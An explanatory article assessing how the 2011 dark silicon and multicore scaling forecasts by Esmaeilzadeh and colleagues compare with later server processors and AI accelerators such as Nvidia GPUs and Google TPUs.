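# How Hadi Esmaeilzadeh's 2011 dark silicon predictions held up in the era of AI accelerators

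## What the 2011 study predicted and how it reached its numbers

Dark silicon is the part of a computer chip that must stay off because of power limits. In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) predicted that more than half of a processor chip would be dark by 2024. They also predicted that putting more cores on each chip, the industry's main way of making processors faster, would give an average speedup of only 7.9 times by then. A core is a unit that can run a program by itself, and desktop processors in 2011 had between two and six.

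Hadi Esmaeilzadeh, then at the University of Washington, wrote the study with Emily Blem and Karthikeyan Sankaralingam of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Renée St. Amant of the University of Texas at Austin and Doug Burger of Microsoft Research. They presented it at a computer architecture conference in June 2011. It dealt with processors running ordinary parallel programs. A revised version, *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2013), appeared in Communications of the ACM with an introduction, *Is Dark Silicon Real?*, that called it a landmark paper. The forecast can now be checked against the chips built since. These include accelerators, which are chips or parts of chips built for a narrow class of computations, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) that run AI systems.

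### From Moore's law to multicore

A processor is made of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number that fit on a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, projected that the number would double every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years, according to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's short history of the law. Manufacturers achieve each doubling by moving to a new process generation with smaller transistors. They label the generations in nanometres, such as 45 nm, 32 nm and 22 nm, though the labels no longer match physical sizes.

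More transistors normally use more power, all of which turns into heat. The power a chip uses for switching is P = αCV²f, where α is the share of the circuitry that switches in a given clock cycle, C is the capacitance (how much charge the circuitry holds per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. Voltage has the strongest effect because the formula squares it.

In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) showed how engineers could shrink transistors without raising a chip's total power. Their method, now called Dennard scaling, was to reduce the voltage by the same factor as the dimensions. One process generation cuts a transistor's length and width to about 0.7 of their former size, which halves its area. Capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7 of their former values, while frequency can rise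 by a factor of 1.4 because smaller transistors switch faster. Switching power is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times frequency, so each transistor's power falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half, of what it was. A chip with twice as many transistors therefore uses about the same total power, and Dennard and colleagues wrote that "the cooling problem is essentially unchanged".

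Real chips followed the rule only loosely. Supply voltages stayed at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s, and power density kept rising even after voltages began to fall, according to the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012). The rule broke down completely in the mid-2000s, at the 90 nm generation, mainly because of leakage. A transistor switches off below a threshold voltage, and Dennard scaling requires engineers to lower that threshold along with the supply voltage. But the current that leaks through a switched-off transistor grows exponentially as the threshold falls. Dennard and colleagues had pointed out in 1974 that this part of a transistor's behaviour did not scale like the rest.

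When voltage stops falling, the same formula gives no reduction in power per transistor. Capacitance still drops to 0.7 of its former value, but frequency rises by a factor of 1.4, so the two cancel. A chip with twice the transistors then draws twice the power. If designers hold the clock frequency constant, each transistor draws 0.7 of its former power, but a chip with twice as many still draws 40% more in total. Unless designers can supply the extra power and remove the extra heat, some of the transistors have to stay off.

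Single-processor clock rates rose about 100-fold per decade before 2004 but only about twofold per decade afterward, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). From about 2004 the industry therefore turned to multicore scaling, which means gaining performance by putting more cores on each new generation of chip. Many researchers expected the number of cores per chip to climb into the hundreds or thousands.

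Others shared Esmaeilzadeh and his co-authors' doubts about this. The National Research Council committee concluded that power would limit even parallel computers within a decade, and Hardavellas (2012) warned of "dense devices we cannot afford to power". The 2011 study added a calculation of how much the power limit would reduce performance, using real processors and programs.

### Amdahl's law

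Power is only half of the study's argument. The other half is that extra cores help only with work that a program can share among them. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, gives the resulting speedup as

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

Here f is the parallel fraction, the share of a program's work that many cores can do at once, and no longer means frequency. S is the speedup of that share. If the work divides perfectly, S equals the number of cores.

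A program that takes 100 seconds on one core and has a parallel fraction of 90% has 90 seconds of work that can be split among cores and 10 seconds that cannot. On ten cores, the parallel work takes 9 seconds, so the program takes 19 seconds and runs about 5.3 times as fast. On a hundred cores it takes 10.9 seconds, a speedup of 9.2. The extra ninety cores less than double the speed, and no number of cores can make the program more than ten times as fast as it was on one.

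### Three models and two scenarios

Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues built their forecast from three models: one of transistors, one of single cores and one of whole chips.

The transistor model covers five process generations, from 45 nm to 8 nm, in two scenarios. The optimistic scenario comes from the 2010 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a set of projections by an industry consortium. The conservative scenario comes from Shekhar Borkar of Intel. In both, Moore's law continues and a transistor's area shrinks 32-fold. Under Dennard scaling, the supply voltage would have fallen to about 18% of its starting value over those generations, but it falls only to 62% in the optimistic scenario and 84% in the conservative one. Clock frequency rises 3.85-fold in the optimistic scenario and 1.34-fold in the conservative one.

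In *The Dark Silicon Implications for Microprocessors*, a slide deck on the same work, Sankaralingam projected that a given circuit's area would shrink 32-fold, while its power would fall only 8.3-fold in the optimistic scenario and 4.5-fold in the conservative one. A chip with 32 times as many transistors, all running at full speed, would therefore need nearly four times its old power in the optimistic scenario and about seven times in the conservative one.

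For single cores, the researchers gathered data on 152 real processors and looked closely at 20 Intel and AMD models from the 45 nm generation. They plotted speed against power, and speed against area, and drew a curve called a Pareto frontier along the edge of each cloud of points. It marks the least power or area at which any of these designs reached a given speed. On these curves, raising a core's score from 15 to 30 on SPEC, a standard test of processor speed, roughly doubles its area and multiplies its power by about 2.7. The researchers then used the factors from the transistor model to project the curves to 8 nm.

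Much of the forecast depends on that last step, in which future cores are modeled as shrunken copies of the best 45 nm cores. The modeled cores can improve only through better transistors, not through better design.

The third model fills a chip with cores and estimates how fast the chip would run a given program. It covers CPU-like chips, with a few fast cores and large caches (small, quick memories on the chip), and GPU-like chips, with many simple cores that switch among many tasks. Each type comes in four arrangements. The cores can all be identical, or the chip can have one large core and many small ones. In the third arrangement, the large core switches off while the small ones share parallel work, and in the fourth, the small cores can merge into a large one. The model also accounts for the time cores spend waiting for data from memory.

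The programs came from PARSEC, a widely used benchmark suite of twelve highly parallel applications. They include a video encoder and a program that prices stock options. Their parallel fractions ranged from 75% to 99.99%.

The study measures every speedup against a four-core Intel Nehalem processor made at 45 nm. That processor's four cores, without their larger caches, also set the limits of 125 watts and 111 square millimetres for all later chips. Within those limits, the researchers searched about 800 configurations for each program. They started with a single core and added more until the chip ran out of area, ran out of power or stopped getting faster. They used the best result as the forecast and counted any core area it left unfilled as dark. Their percentages therefore include both area that the power budget could not supply and area that the program could not use.

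Most of the model's simplifications raise the speedups it predicts. For example, it ignores the time cores lose coordinating with one another and assumes that parallel work divides without limit. When the researchers compared its output with measurements from a four-core Pentium 4 system and with simulations of a GPU, the model overestimated the speedup for all but two programs. They therefore presented their figures as a ceiling and expected real chips to do worse.

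### A worked example

One core of the Core 2 Duo T9900, a two-core Intel processor, shows how power replaces area as the limit. At 45 nm the core occupies 22.3 mm² and draws 15.63 W. The area budget is enough for about five such cores and the power budget for eight, so area is the limit and the whole chip can be on.

At 8 nm in the optimistic scenario, the same core shrinks to 0.71 mm² and draws 1.88 W. About 156 cores fit into the area, but 125 W can run only about 67 of them, which leaves some 57% of the core area dark. That percentage is calculated from the study's figures and does not appear in the study. In the conservative scenario, where each core would still draw about 3.4 W, the same calculation gives roughly 36 running cores and 77% of the area dark.

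The example also shows how generous the optimistic scenario was. Each of the 67 cores would run at 11.78 GHz, up from 3.06 GHz. With thirteen times as many working cores, each almost four times as fast, the chip would do about fifty times as much work on perfectly parallel code, even with more than half its area dark. Esmaeilzadeh and his co-authors used the T9900 to explain speedups of this size, and added that the consensus was that such power efficiency was unlikely.

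### The predictions

The study's headline figures come from its optimistic scenario. In that scenario, 21% of the chip would be dark at 22 nm, which Esmaeilzadeh and his coauthors expected in 2012, and over 50% would be dark at 8 nm. The average speedup through 2024 would be 7.9 times. In the conservative scenario, the average speedup at 8 nm would be 3.7 times. Sankaralingam gave the dark share at 8 nm as 51% in the optimistic scenario and 71% in the conservative one.

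| At 8 nm, relative to the four-core Nehalem | Optimistic scenario | Conservative scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Year assumed for 8 nm in 2011 | 2024 | 2018 |
| Share of core area dark | 51% | 71% |
| Average speedup, twelve PARSEC programs | 7.9× | 3.7× |
| Best speedup of any one program | 46.6× | 10.9× |
| Average speedup, GPU-like chips only | 2.7× | 2.4× |
| Perfectly parallel code, simple Amdahl model | 59× | 11.3× |

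Esmaeilzadeh and his colleagues called the ITRS projections "much too optimistic" and wrote that the conservative ones tracked recent history more closely. They therefore thought the famous 7.9× speedup, which assumes the ITRS projections, was too high.

Another well-known number, the "24-fold gap", is easy to misread because it is a difference between two speedups. Doubling performance in each of five generations would give a speedup of 32 times, which is about 24 more than the predicted 7.9. The 2024 processor would therefore be about a quarter as fast as the target. The target was also steeper than the industry's actual record. Sankaralingam put the recent trend at 34% a year, which compounds to about 18 times in ten years.

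The yearly rate for the 7.9-fold gain changed between 2011 and 2013. In 2011, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues spread the gain over the fourteen years from 2010 to 2024, which makes 16% a year. By 2013 they expected the 8 nm generation in 2018, ten years after the first 45 nm processors, and restated the same gain as 23% a year. Esmaeilzadeh repeated that rate in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon*. Both versions predict the same gain from five generations of shrinking, but the 2013 version places it six years sooner. The conservative rate was 14% a year in both, because that scenario had placed 8 nm in 2018 from the start.

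The boldest prediction was that Moore's law would end for economic reasons, well before it met any physical barrier. Each process generation is enormously expensive to develop, and buyers pay for it because the new chips are better. Esmaeilzadeh and his co-authors argued that if the extra transistors had to stay dark, manufacturers could no longer justify the expense. They thought the industry might reach that point "in as few as three to five years", or between 2014 and 2016. They didn't expect manufacturers to go on selling chips that were half dark, and wrote in the 2013 version that smaller chips were more likely.

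### Exceptions and conditions

A lack of parallel work limited most of the programs more than power did. The researchers relaxed one limit at a time at 8 nm in the optimistic scenario. When they raised the power budget from 125 W to as much as 500 W, eight of the twelve programs still sped up no more than about tenfold, because they had too little parallel work. When they kept the budget at 125 W and raised the parallel fraction to 99%, most programs sped up only about 15-fold. In the 2013 version, they name the lack of parallelism as the primary cause of the performance gap. They also report that the ideal CPU-like chip at 8 nm would have 442 cores, but that 35 cores would deliver 90% of its speedup.

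The researchers also tried a highly parallel program, a ray tracer, which draws images by following the paths of light. The best chip for it at 8 nm would have 4,864 cores and only 8% dark silicon. They used this result to explain why an existing Nvidia GPU, Fermi, already had 512 cores when their own GPU-like designs typically had fewer than 256. They assumed that Fermi had been designed for graphics. The power budgets of real GPUs had also been rising gradually, while the study held power fixed. The ray tracer matters for any later test of the forecast because it shows that the half-dark chip was predicted for a particular mix of programs at a particular power budget, and that a chip for one very parallel task could avoid most of the dark silicon.

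The low average for GPU-like chips, 2.7 times, should be interpreted the same way, since it describes general-purpose programs on simple cores. The model did not include specialised computing units, which are circuits built for one type of operation and which later made GPUs much faster at AI. Esmaeilzadeh and his co-authors acknowledged that such units had contributed to the GPU speedups measured by Intel researchers.

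The forecast was also conditional. In the 2013 version, Esmaeilzadeh and his colleagues wrote that multicore scaling would fall short "without a breakthrough in process technology or microarchitecture" (the processor's internal design). They thought two directions were promising. The first was specialisation. Earlier research had found that a chip designed for a single application could be about a thousand times as efficient as a general-purpose processor. Designing such a chip for every fast-changing program was impractical, but programmable accelerators such as GPUs could capture part of the gain for certain kinds of work. The second was to save energy on each calculation by accepting small errors in programs that can tolerate them.

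## General-purpose processors since 2011

### Transistors

Clock speeds since 2011 have stayed close to the conservative scenario. The Core 2 Duo T9900's clock speed of 3.06 GHz at 45 nm would have risen to 11.78 GHz at 8 nm in the optimistic scenario and to about 4.1 GHz, a 34% gain, in the conservative one. AMD's 256-core EPYC 9996 server processor has a top speed of 4.1 GHz, according to Tom's Hardware. TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip* listed it for release in late 2026. A related model planned for late 2027 should reach 5.15 GHz, less than half the optimistic figure.

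The optimistic scenario overestimated clock speeds early on. In it, clocks reached 2.38 times their 45 nm level by the 22 nm generation, or about 7.3 GHz for the same core. One generation later, at 14 nm, Intel's largest multicore processor ran at 3.4 GHz with one core active and at 2.2 GHz with all 24, according to slides by the Stanford computer scientist John Hennessy (*The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, 2019).

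Voltages are harder to compare, because processors now adjust them continuously as the workload changes. A more useful measure is the energy one core uses per clock cycle, which depends on both voltage and capacitance. Each Nehalem core in the 2011 study drew 31.25 W at 3.2 GHz, or 9.8 nanojoules per cycle. The EPYC 9996 has a 600 W power budget for 256 cores with a base clock of 2.55 GHz, which works out to 0.92 nanojoules per core per cycle. This is about 10.6 times less than Nehalem, while the optimistic scenario implied about 32 times less and the conservative one about 6 times less.

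The real figure is therefore closer to the conservative scenario, and reaching it took more process generations than the study covered. AMD's *Agentic AI* (2026) confirms that the new chip uses a 2 nm process, which by the usual labels is about eight generations after 45 nm, compared with five in the study. But the 600 W also powers caches and memory connections, which the study left out, and today's cores are more complex, so the transistors probably improved by more than 10.6 times.

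### Speedup

According to Hennessy, processor performance grew by 40% a year for over 40 years. Single-core growth has fallen far below that rate. In a chart from his 2018 textbook with David Patterson, the best single-core SPEC score rose by about 12% a year from 2011 to 2015 and by 3.5% a year after that. Designers are still improving cores, and AMD's 2026 cores do 20% more work per clock cycle than the previous generation, according to ServerNews' *AMD EPYC Venice 9006* (2026).

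Whole chips gained much more, partly because manufacturers let them use more power. AMD's first EPYC processor, in 2017, had 32 cores and a 180 W budget. The 2026 generation has 18 times its throughput, according to StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* (2026), or a gain of 38% a year. Its budget is 600 W, so throughput per watt rose 5.4 times, or 21% a year. That is close to the 23% a year in the 2013 version of the optimistic forecast, but the forecast was for single programs, most of which have some work that cores cannot share. Server throughput is the total work done on many independent jobs, where Amdahl's law hardly matters.

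A fairer comparison starts from the study's own baseline, the four-core Nehalem at 125 W. That much power would run about 53 of the EPYC 9996's cores. At 2.55 GHz, those cores complete 10.6 times as many clock cycles per second as the four Nehalem cores. They also do about 1.9 times as much work per cycle, judging by the 18-fold gain since 2017 after allowing for the extra cores and a slightly higher base clock. Together, these give a speedup of about 20 times on perfectly parallel code. A single core at its top speed would be about 2.5 times as fast as a Nehalem core.

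Amdahl's law then gives the speedup for a program with some serial work. The table shows the results of the same calculation for both scenarios and the real chip.

| At 125 W, relative to the 45 nm Nehalem | Optimistic scenario | Conservative scenario | EPYC 9996 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One core on serial work | 3.85× | 1.34× | 2.5× |
| Perfectly parallel code | 59× | 11.3× | 20× |
| Program with a 90% parallel fraction | 11× | 3.4× | 6× |

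On this estimate, real processors fell between the two scenarios. The PARSEC average at equal power would probably also fall between the predicted speedups of 3.7 and 7.9 times. Part of the improvement came from better core designs, which the study's model did not allow for.

The estimate is rough. It may be too low because it ignores any improvement in work per cycle between 2008 and 2017 and attributes the whole chip's power to the cores. It could also be too high, since PARSEC programs make cores wait for one another, while independent server jobs do not. The EPYC 9996 arrived two years after the study's latest date for 8 nm and eight years after its earliest.

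SPEC scores do not easily solve these problems because the benchmark has changed. The 2011 study used the 2006 version, which has a different scale from the 2017 version. AMD (2026) estimated a score of 1,944 for a 136-core, 300 W Arm processor on the 2017 version's throughput test. That processor uses 2.2 W per core, close to the EPYC's 2.3 W, which supports the power figures above.

The EPYC 9996 differs from the study most in its power budget, which is nearly five times the study's. At its full 600 W, the chip would do nearly 100 times as much perfectly parallel work as the Nehalem.

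### Dark area

The dark share of a real chip is hard to measure, partly because researchers count it differently. The 2011 percentages also included area that a program could not use. *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) objected that the study had confused a physical limit with Amdahl's law and "prematurely declared the death of parallelism". This is a fair criticism of the headline percentage, but less so of the analysis behind it, in which the researchers varied power and parallelism separately.

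Michael Taylor, then at the University of California, San Diego, used a broader definition in *Is Dark Silicon Useful?* (2012). He counted as dark any circuit that runs below full speed or only part of the time. By that definition, a processor's built-in graphics unit is dark while the chip compiles code. Large caches are also dark, because a chip reads only a small part of them at any moment. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (Pedram, Richardson and colleagues, 2016) described the last and largest level of cache as dark almost all the time.

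Hennessy made one of the few estimates for a specific chip. He calculated in 2019 that a 64-core processor at 7 nm could run 46 cores at 180 W or 56 at 220 W, leaving 28% or 12% of the cores dark. His slides took their power trend from the 2011 study, so the estimate is not an independent check on that study. Later that year, AMD released a 64-core, 7 nm processor with a 225 W power budget. It could run all 64 cores, but at a base clock of 2.25 GHz, well below the 4 GHz in Hennessy's power-limited case.

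Taylor described four responses to dark silicon. Designers could run cores slowly, make chips smaller, fill the spare area with specialised circuits, or replace the transistor with a better switch. He expected the eventual answer to combine all four.

#### Slower cores

Taylor called slowed-down circuits "dim silicon". Running all 24 cores of Hennessy's 14 nm Intel chip at 3.4 GHz would take about 255 W, but the power budget was 165 W. Intel could have run about 15 cores at 3.4 GHz and left nine dark. Instead, it ran all 24 at 2.2 GHz, which gives about the same total number of clock cycles per second.

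The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much the power limit holds back a chip with no dark cores. Running all 256 cores of the EPYC 9996 at 4.1 GHz would take at least 965 W, and probably more because higher clocks need higher voltages. The 600 W limit could power at most 159 cores at that speed. It is therefore equivalent to losing at least 38% of the cores, even though every core can stay on.

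Within months of the 2011 study, three Purdue University researchers argued for slower cores in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar, 2011). They pointed out that processors spend much of their time waiting for memory, and a slower clock does not make that wait longer. In one of their examples, a program spends 80% of its time waiting for memory and 20% computing. Halving the clock speed doubles the computing time, so the program takes 1.2 times as long overall. Each core uses half the power, so twice as many can run. Together they do 2/1.2, or about 1.67, times as much work.

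Esmaeilzadeh and his co-authors had ruled out lowering frequency alone because lowering voltage with it saves more energy. Sohail and his colleagues answered that once the voltage is as low as it can go, lowering the frequency is the only choice left. They projected that at 11 nm, keeping every core on at a lower frequency would perform 81% better than dark silicon on programs that use memory heavily and about the same on programs that mostly compute.

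Sohail and colleagues' best case needed clocks below 1 GHz in later generations, which would make each task slow. They therefore also proposed a moderate version for business servers, with many but not all cores on. It gave 29% more throughput than dark silicon while keeping total response times within 10%. Modern server chips, with all their cores on and base clocks between 2 and 3 GHz, are a similar compromise. Sohail and colleagues were right that designers could avoid switched-off cores, but they acknowledged that slower clocks would not recover all the performance lost to the power limit.

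Chips can also be dim part of the time. Intel's Turbo Boost lets a processor exceed its sustained power while it is still cool. Taylor's most extreme example was an Arm phone core that drew too much power to run for more than ten seconds.

Core counts reflect the same compromise. Taylor observed in 2012 that manufacturers were multiplying core counts by about 1.4 each generation, although the transistors would have allowed them to double. An increase from four cores to 53 at equal power over eight generations is about the same rate.

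#### Smaller chips, specialised circuits and new devices

Like Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues, Pedram and colleagues expected chips to shrink. Taylor doubted this because shrinking a chip would save little money, and a competitor could use the extra area to make a better product. If the silicon in a $200 processor costs $10, halving its area saves $5, and halving it again saves only $2.50. Shrinking a chip also concentrates its heat.

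The total amount of silicon in high-end server processors kept growing, as Taylor expected, though each piece can be small. AMD builds its server processors from chiplets, separate pieces of silicon joined in one package, and AMD (2026) describes chiplets as the foundation for the EPYC range's scale.

Specialised circuits make good use of dark area, because a chip can hold many of them and power only the ones in use. Taylor's group designed small circuits for frequently used code and cut the energy per instruction from 91 picojoules to 8. A conventional core uses most of that energy to fetch and decode instructions and move data, work that a fixed circuit largely avoids. GPUs and TPUs were the forms of specialisation that mattered most for AI.

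The 2011 study kept its standing among researchers as the field moved this way. *Fifty Years of ISCA* (Upasani, Sinclair and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the conference where the study was presented, placed it before the turn to specialisation. Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues looked back on the study in *RETROSPECTIVE* (2023), an invited contribution to an anniversary volume. The volume's editors chose 98 papers from 1,077, according to SIGARCH, the computer architecture group of the Association for Computing Machinery. They were looking for significant and memorable work, so the study's inclusion does not show that its forecasts were accurate.

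Taylor had little hope for a new device. He regarded improved transistor shapes, such as the FinFET, whose current flows through a raised fin, as one-time gains. Even with these shapes, cutting leakage tenfold at room temperature requires raising the threshold voltage by at least 60 millivolts, however small the transistor. The possible replacements he listed, such as tiny mechanical relays, were not ready in 2012, and processors in 2026 still use the same basic type of transistor.

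### The economic wall

The prediction that Moore's law might end for economic reasons between 2014 and 2016 was wrong. Manufacturers went on to make chips at 14, 10, 7, 5 and 3 nm. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes AMD's processors, began volume production at 2 nm in late 2025 and was expanding output at five factories in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD begins production ramp of 256-core EPYC Venice*.

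The study was right that the economics would get harder. Hennessy noted in 2019 that the cost of a transistor was falling more slowly because factories had become expensive, and that a chip maker pays for every transistor, whether or not it is used. New generations also arrived further apart, and in about 2016 the industry stopped updating the ITRS, the source of the optimistic scenario.

The forecast did not account for a shift in demand, described by Hennessy, from desktop computers to phones and very large data centres. Esmaeilzadeh and his co-authors assumed that faster multicore processors had to justify the cost of each generation. But phone makers would pay for transistors that saved battery power. Cloud companies could fill hundreds of cores with separate customers' jobs, so they didn't need any one program to be highly parallel.

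The researchers had not studied servers directly. In the 2013 version, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues acknowledged that server work is unusually parallel, but they expected competition for memory, storage and network connections to make some of it serial. They thought dark silicon would appear wherever the effective parallel fraction fell below 99%. They may have been right about the power limit, but companies still bought server processors. By 2026, AMD attributed growing demand for its server processors to AI as well as cloud computing.

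Power limits can even be a reason to buy the next generation of processors. AMD lists the power available to each rack of servers among its customers' main constraints. A data centre that cannot get more electricity can still do more work by replacing its processors with more efficient ones, even if the new chips never run every core at full speed.

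## GPUs and TPUs: where the gains for AI came from

AI chips improved far faster after 2011 than Esmaeilzadeh and his co-authors expected of processors, and better transistors explain only a small part of the gain. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, calculated that the peak speed of a single Nvidia GPU running neural networks had risen about 1,000-fold in ten years, and he credited manufacturing with a factor of only 2.5. Most of the rest came from designing the chips for one kind of work.

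### Why neural networks suit these chips

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, the values learned in training. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication. To multiply two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, a chip computes a million results, each the sum of 1,000 products. No result depends on any other, so the chip can work on all of them at once. The parallel fraction is close to 100%, as it was for the 2011 study's ray tracer.

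Matrix multiplication also reuses data. The same example takes a billion multiplications but has only two million input numbers, each used in 1,000 multiplications. This reuse saves energy because fetching a number can take far more energy than using it. According to figures that Dally took from the engineer Mark Horowitz, reading a 32-bit number from main memory takes 640 picojoules, while multiplying two such numbers takes 3.7. If the chip reads each input from main memory only once, those reads take about 1.3 picojoules per multiplication on average.

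Finally, neural networks can work well with low-precision arithmetic, meaning calculations with numbers stored in 16, 8 or 4 bits instead of 32 or 64. At 4 bits, accuracy can depend on how the numbers are scaled. Dally (2023) reported results in *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* for BERT, a language model that scored 87.5% on a reading test with 32-bit numbers. With plain 4-bit numbers, its score fell by 80 percentage points. When Nvidia's engineers gave every group of 64 numbers its own scale factor, the loss was 0.7 points.

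### How matrix units save energy

A processor spends energy fetching and decoding each instruction as well as carrying it out. In one Arm processor core, an instruction takes about 250 picojoules, of which only 0.03 picojoules goes to adding two 16-bit numbers. GPUs have simpler cores, but they still spend about 30 picojoules on each instruction and on fetching the numbers it needs. Nvidia addressed this by making each instruction do more arithmetic. The table uses Dally's energy figures, which he adjusted to a 45 nm process.

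| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic | Overhead | Total per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and one addition | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 30 pJ | 15.8 pJ |
| Four multiplications and four additions | 8 | 6 pJ | 30 pJ | 4.5 pJ |
| Multiplication of two 4 × 4 matrices, with addition | 128 | 110 pJ | 30 pJ | 1.1 pJ |

In 2017, Nvidia introduced tensor cores, units that run a matrix instruction. This instruction cuts the energy per operation about 14-fold without any change in the transistors.

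Arithmetic takes less energy when numbers have fewer bits. A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the number of bits cuts the work to about a quarter. Multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2 picojoules, about 18 times less than multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the circuit is 27 times smaller. The energy needed to move and store numbers also falls in proportion to the number of bits. Using fewer bits therefore lets a chip do much more arithmetic within the same power budget and area.

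### Google's TPUs

Google built its first TPU, a 28 nm chip, because it expected that speech recognition alone would otherwise force it to double its data centres. *The Accelerator Wall*, by Fuchs and Wentzlaff, uses the chip as a case study in specialisation. The TPU's core is a systolic array, a grid of simple units that each multiply two 8-bit numbers, add the product to a running total and pass data to their neighbours, so a value read from memory once can be used in many multiplications. A separate circuit applies the simple functions that neural networks use between layers. Google's engineers reported in 2017 that the TPU was up to 80 times as energy-efficient as CPUs on neural networks.

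Later TPUs have more arrays and faster clocks. *ReGate* (Xue and Huang, 2025) lists two arrays of 128 × 128 units at 700 MHz for the 2017 TPU v2 and eight at 1,750 MHz for the 2023 TPU v5p, though the v5p's array count is inferred from public data. At two operations per unit per cycle, peak speed rose tenfold, from 46 trillion to 459 trillion operations per second, or about 47% a year. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its main memory, rose only 4.6-fold.

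Google has since introduced the v6e and v7 TPUs. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the v6e offers almost six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100. Part of that advantage comes from pricing, because Google pays roughly what its chips cost to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin.

### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

Dally updated his breakdown in a May 2026 lecture at the National University of Singapore (*NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, 2026). By then the gain since 2012 had reached 5,000-fold.

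| Source of gain | Dally's 2023 figures | Dally's 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller numbers | 16× (32 to 8 bits) | 32× (32 to 4 bits) |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | about 13× (implied by the total) |
| Manufacturing | 2.5× (28 nm to 5 nm) | 3× (28 nm to 4 nm) |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Two pieces of silicon per GPU | none | 2× |
| Total | 1,000× | 5,000× |

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Engineers can set many of a network's weights to zero with little loss of accuracy. Nvidia's chips double their peak speed when half the weights are zero in a regular pattern, but networks without that pattern get no benefit.

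Dally measured the manufacturing gain as performance per watt. The move from 28 nm to 4 nm spans about five generations, the same number as in the 2011 study. The study's optimistic scenario implied 32 times as much work per unit of energy over that span, and its conservative scenario about six times, compared with Dally's figure of three times. By this measure, even the conservative scenario overestimated the gains from transistors. At a 2024 workshop, Dally said that further efficiency gains were unlikely to come from smaller transistors, according to the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025).

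The breakdown still understates what manufacturing contributed, because matrix units are themselves built from transistors. It also leaves out power. Dally told the workshop that performance had risen 5,000-fold since 2012 and energy efficiency 1,250-fold, which means each GPU drew about four times as much power. Some of the gain he credits to design probably came from the extra power.

The thousandfold figure also compares 32-bit operations with 8-bit ones. For a fixed 16-bit format, Rahman (2024) found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that peak speed rose 36% a year. The speed of AI chips is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on fractional numbers they perform per second. In *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, Rahman (2024) found that energy efficiency rose 40% a year.

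Epoch AI's price series covers 24 chips sold from 2023 to 2025. It multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits per operation, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not count as an improvement. Performance per dollar still rose 49% a year by this measure, though almost all of the growth came after mid-2024, when buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

| Measure | Growth per year |
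|---|---|
| 2011 forecast, optimistic scenario: program speed at fixed power | 16% |
| Doubling in each of five generations, 2010 to 2024 | 28% |
| AI chips, peak 16-bit FLOP/s (Rahman) | 36% |
| AI chips, energy efficiency (Rahman) | 40% |
| AI chips, performance per dollar, 2023 to 2025 (Epoch AI) | 49% |
| Nvidia GPUs, peak speed in any number format (Dally) | about 100% |

Since the study held power fixed, energy efficiency is the closest measure to compare with its forecast, and efficiency grew faster than even the 28% target. But all of the measured rates in the table are based on peak speeds from specifications, while the forecast was about how fast programs would run.

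### Peak speed and program speed

Peak FLOP/s is the speed a chip reaches when every arithmetic unit is busy in every cycle, but real programs spend much of their time waiting for data. On Dally's chart, Nvidia's A100 is ten times as fast as its predecessor, the V100. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, reports that the A100 ran six standard AI training programs between 1.2 and 2.2 times as fast as the V100.

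Part of the difference comes from the chart, which switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers between the two chips and starts counting the speedup from sparsity. Each change doubles the peak, and without them the gain is about 2.5 times. Large matrix multiplications ran 2.2 to 2.5 times faster. The rest of each program depended more on memory.

The six measured speedups average about 1.8 times. The chips came out in 2017 and 2020, so program speed grew by about 22% a year. That rate covers only one generation, but it falls between the 16% forecast and the 28% target, and is well below the growth in peak speed.

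*Defying Moore* explains the effect with a version of Amdahl's law in which memory takes the place of serial work. Suppose a chip spends 64% of its time on arithmetic, 26% on reading memory and 10% on other delays. Moving the design from 12 nm to 3 nm could speed up the arithmetic 14.5-fold and the other delays about 2.6-fold, but leave memory bandwidth unchanged. The overall speedup would be 1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26 + 0.10/2.6), or about 2.9-fold, compared with the eightfold gain that three generations of Moore's law would traditionally have given.

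Chatbots need a lot of memory bandwidth. A large language model writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time, and the chip must read all of the model's weights for each token. A chip serving a single user uses each weight only once per read, so it loses most of the benefit of data reuse. Serving many users together restores some of that benefit. Dally projected that an H100 with ten times the memory bandwidth would run one language model 3.6 times as fast with many users at once, and 8.9 times as fast when each token had to arrive within 20 milliseconds.

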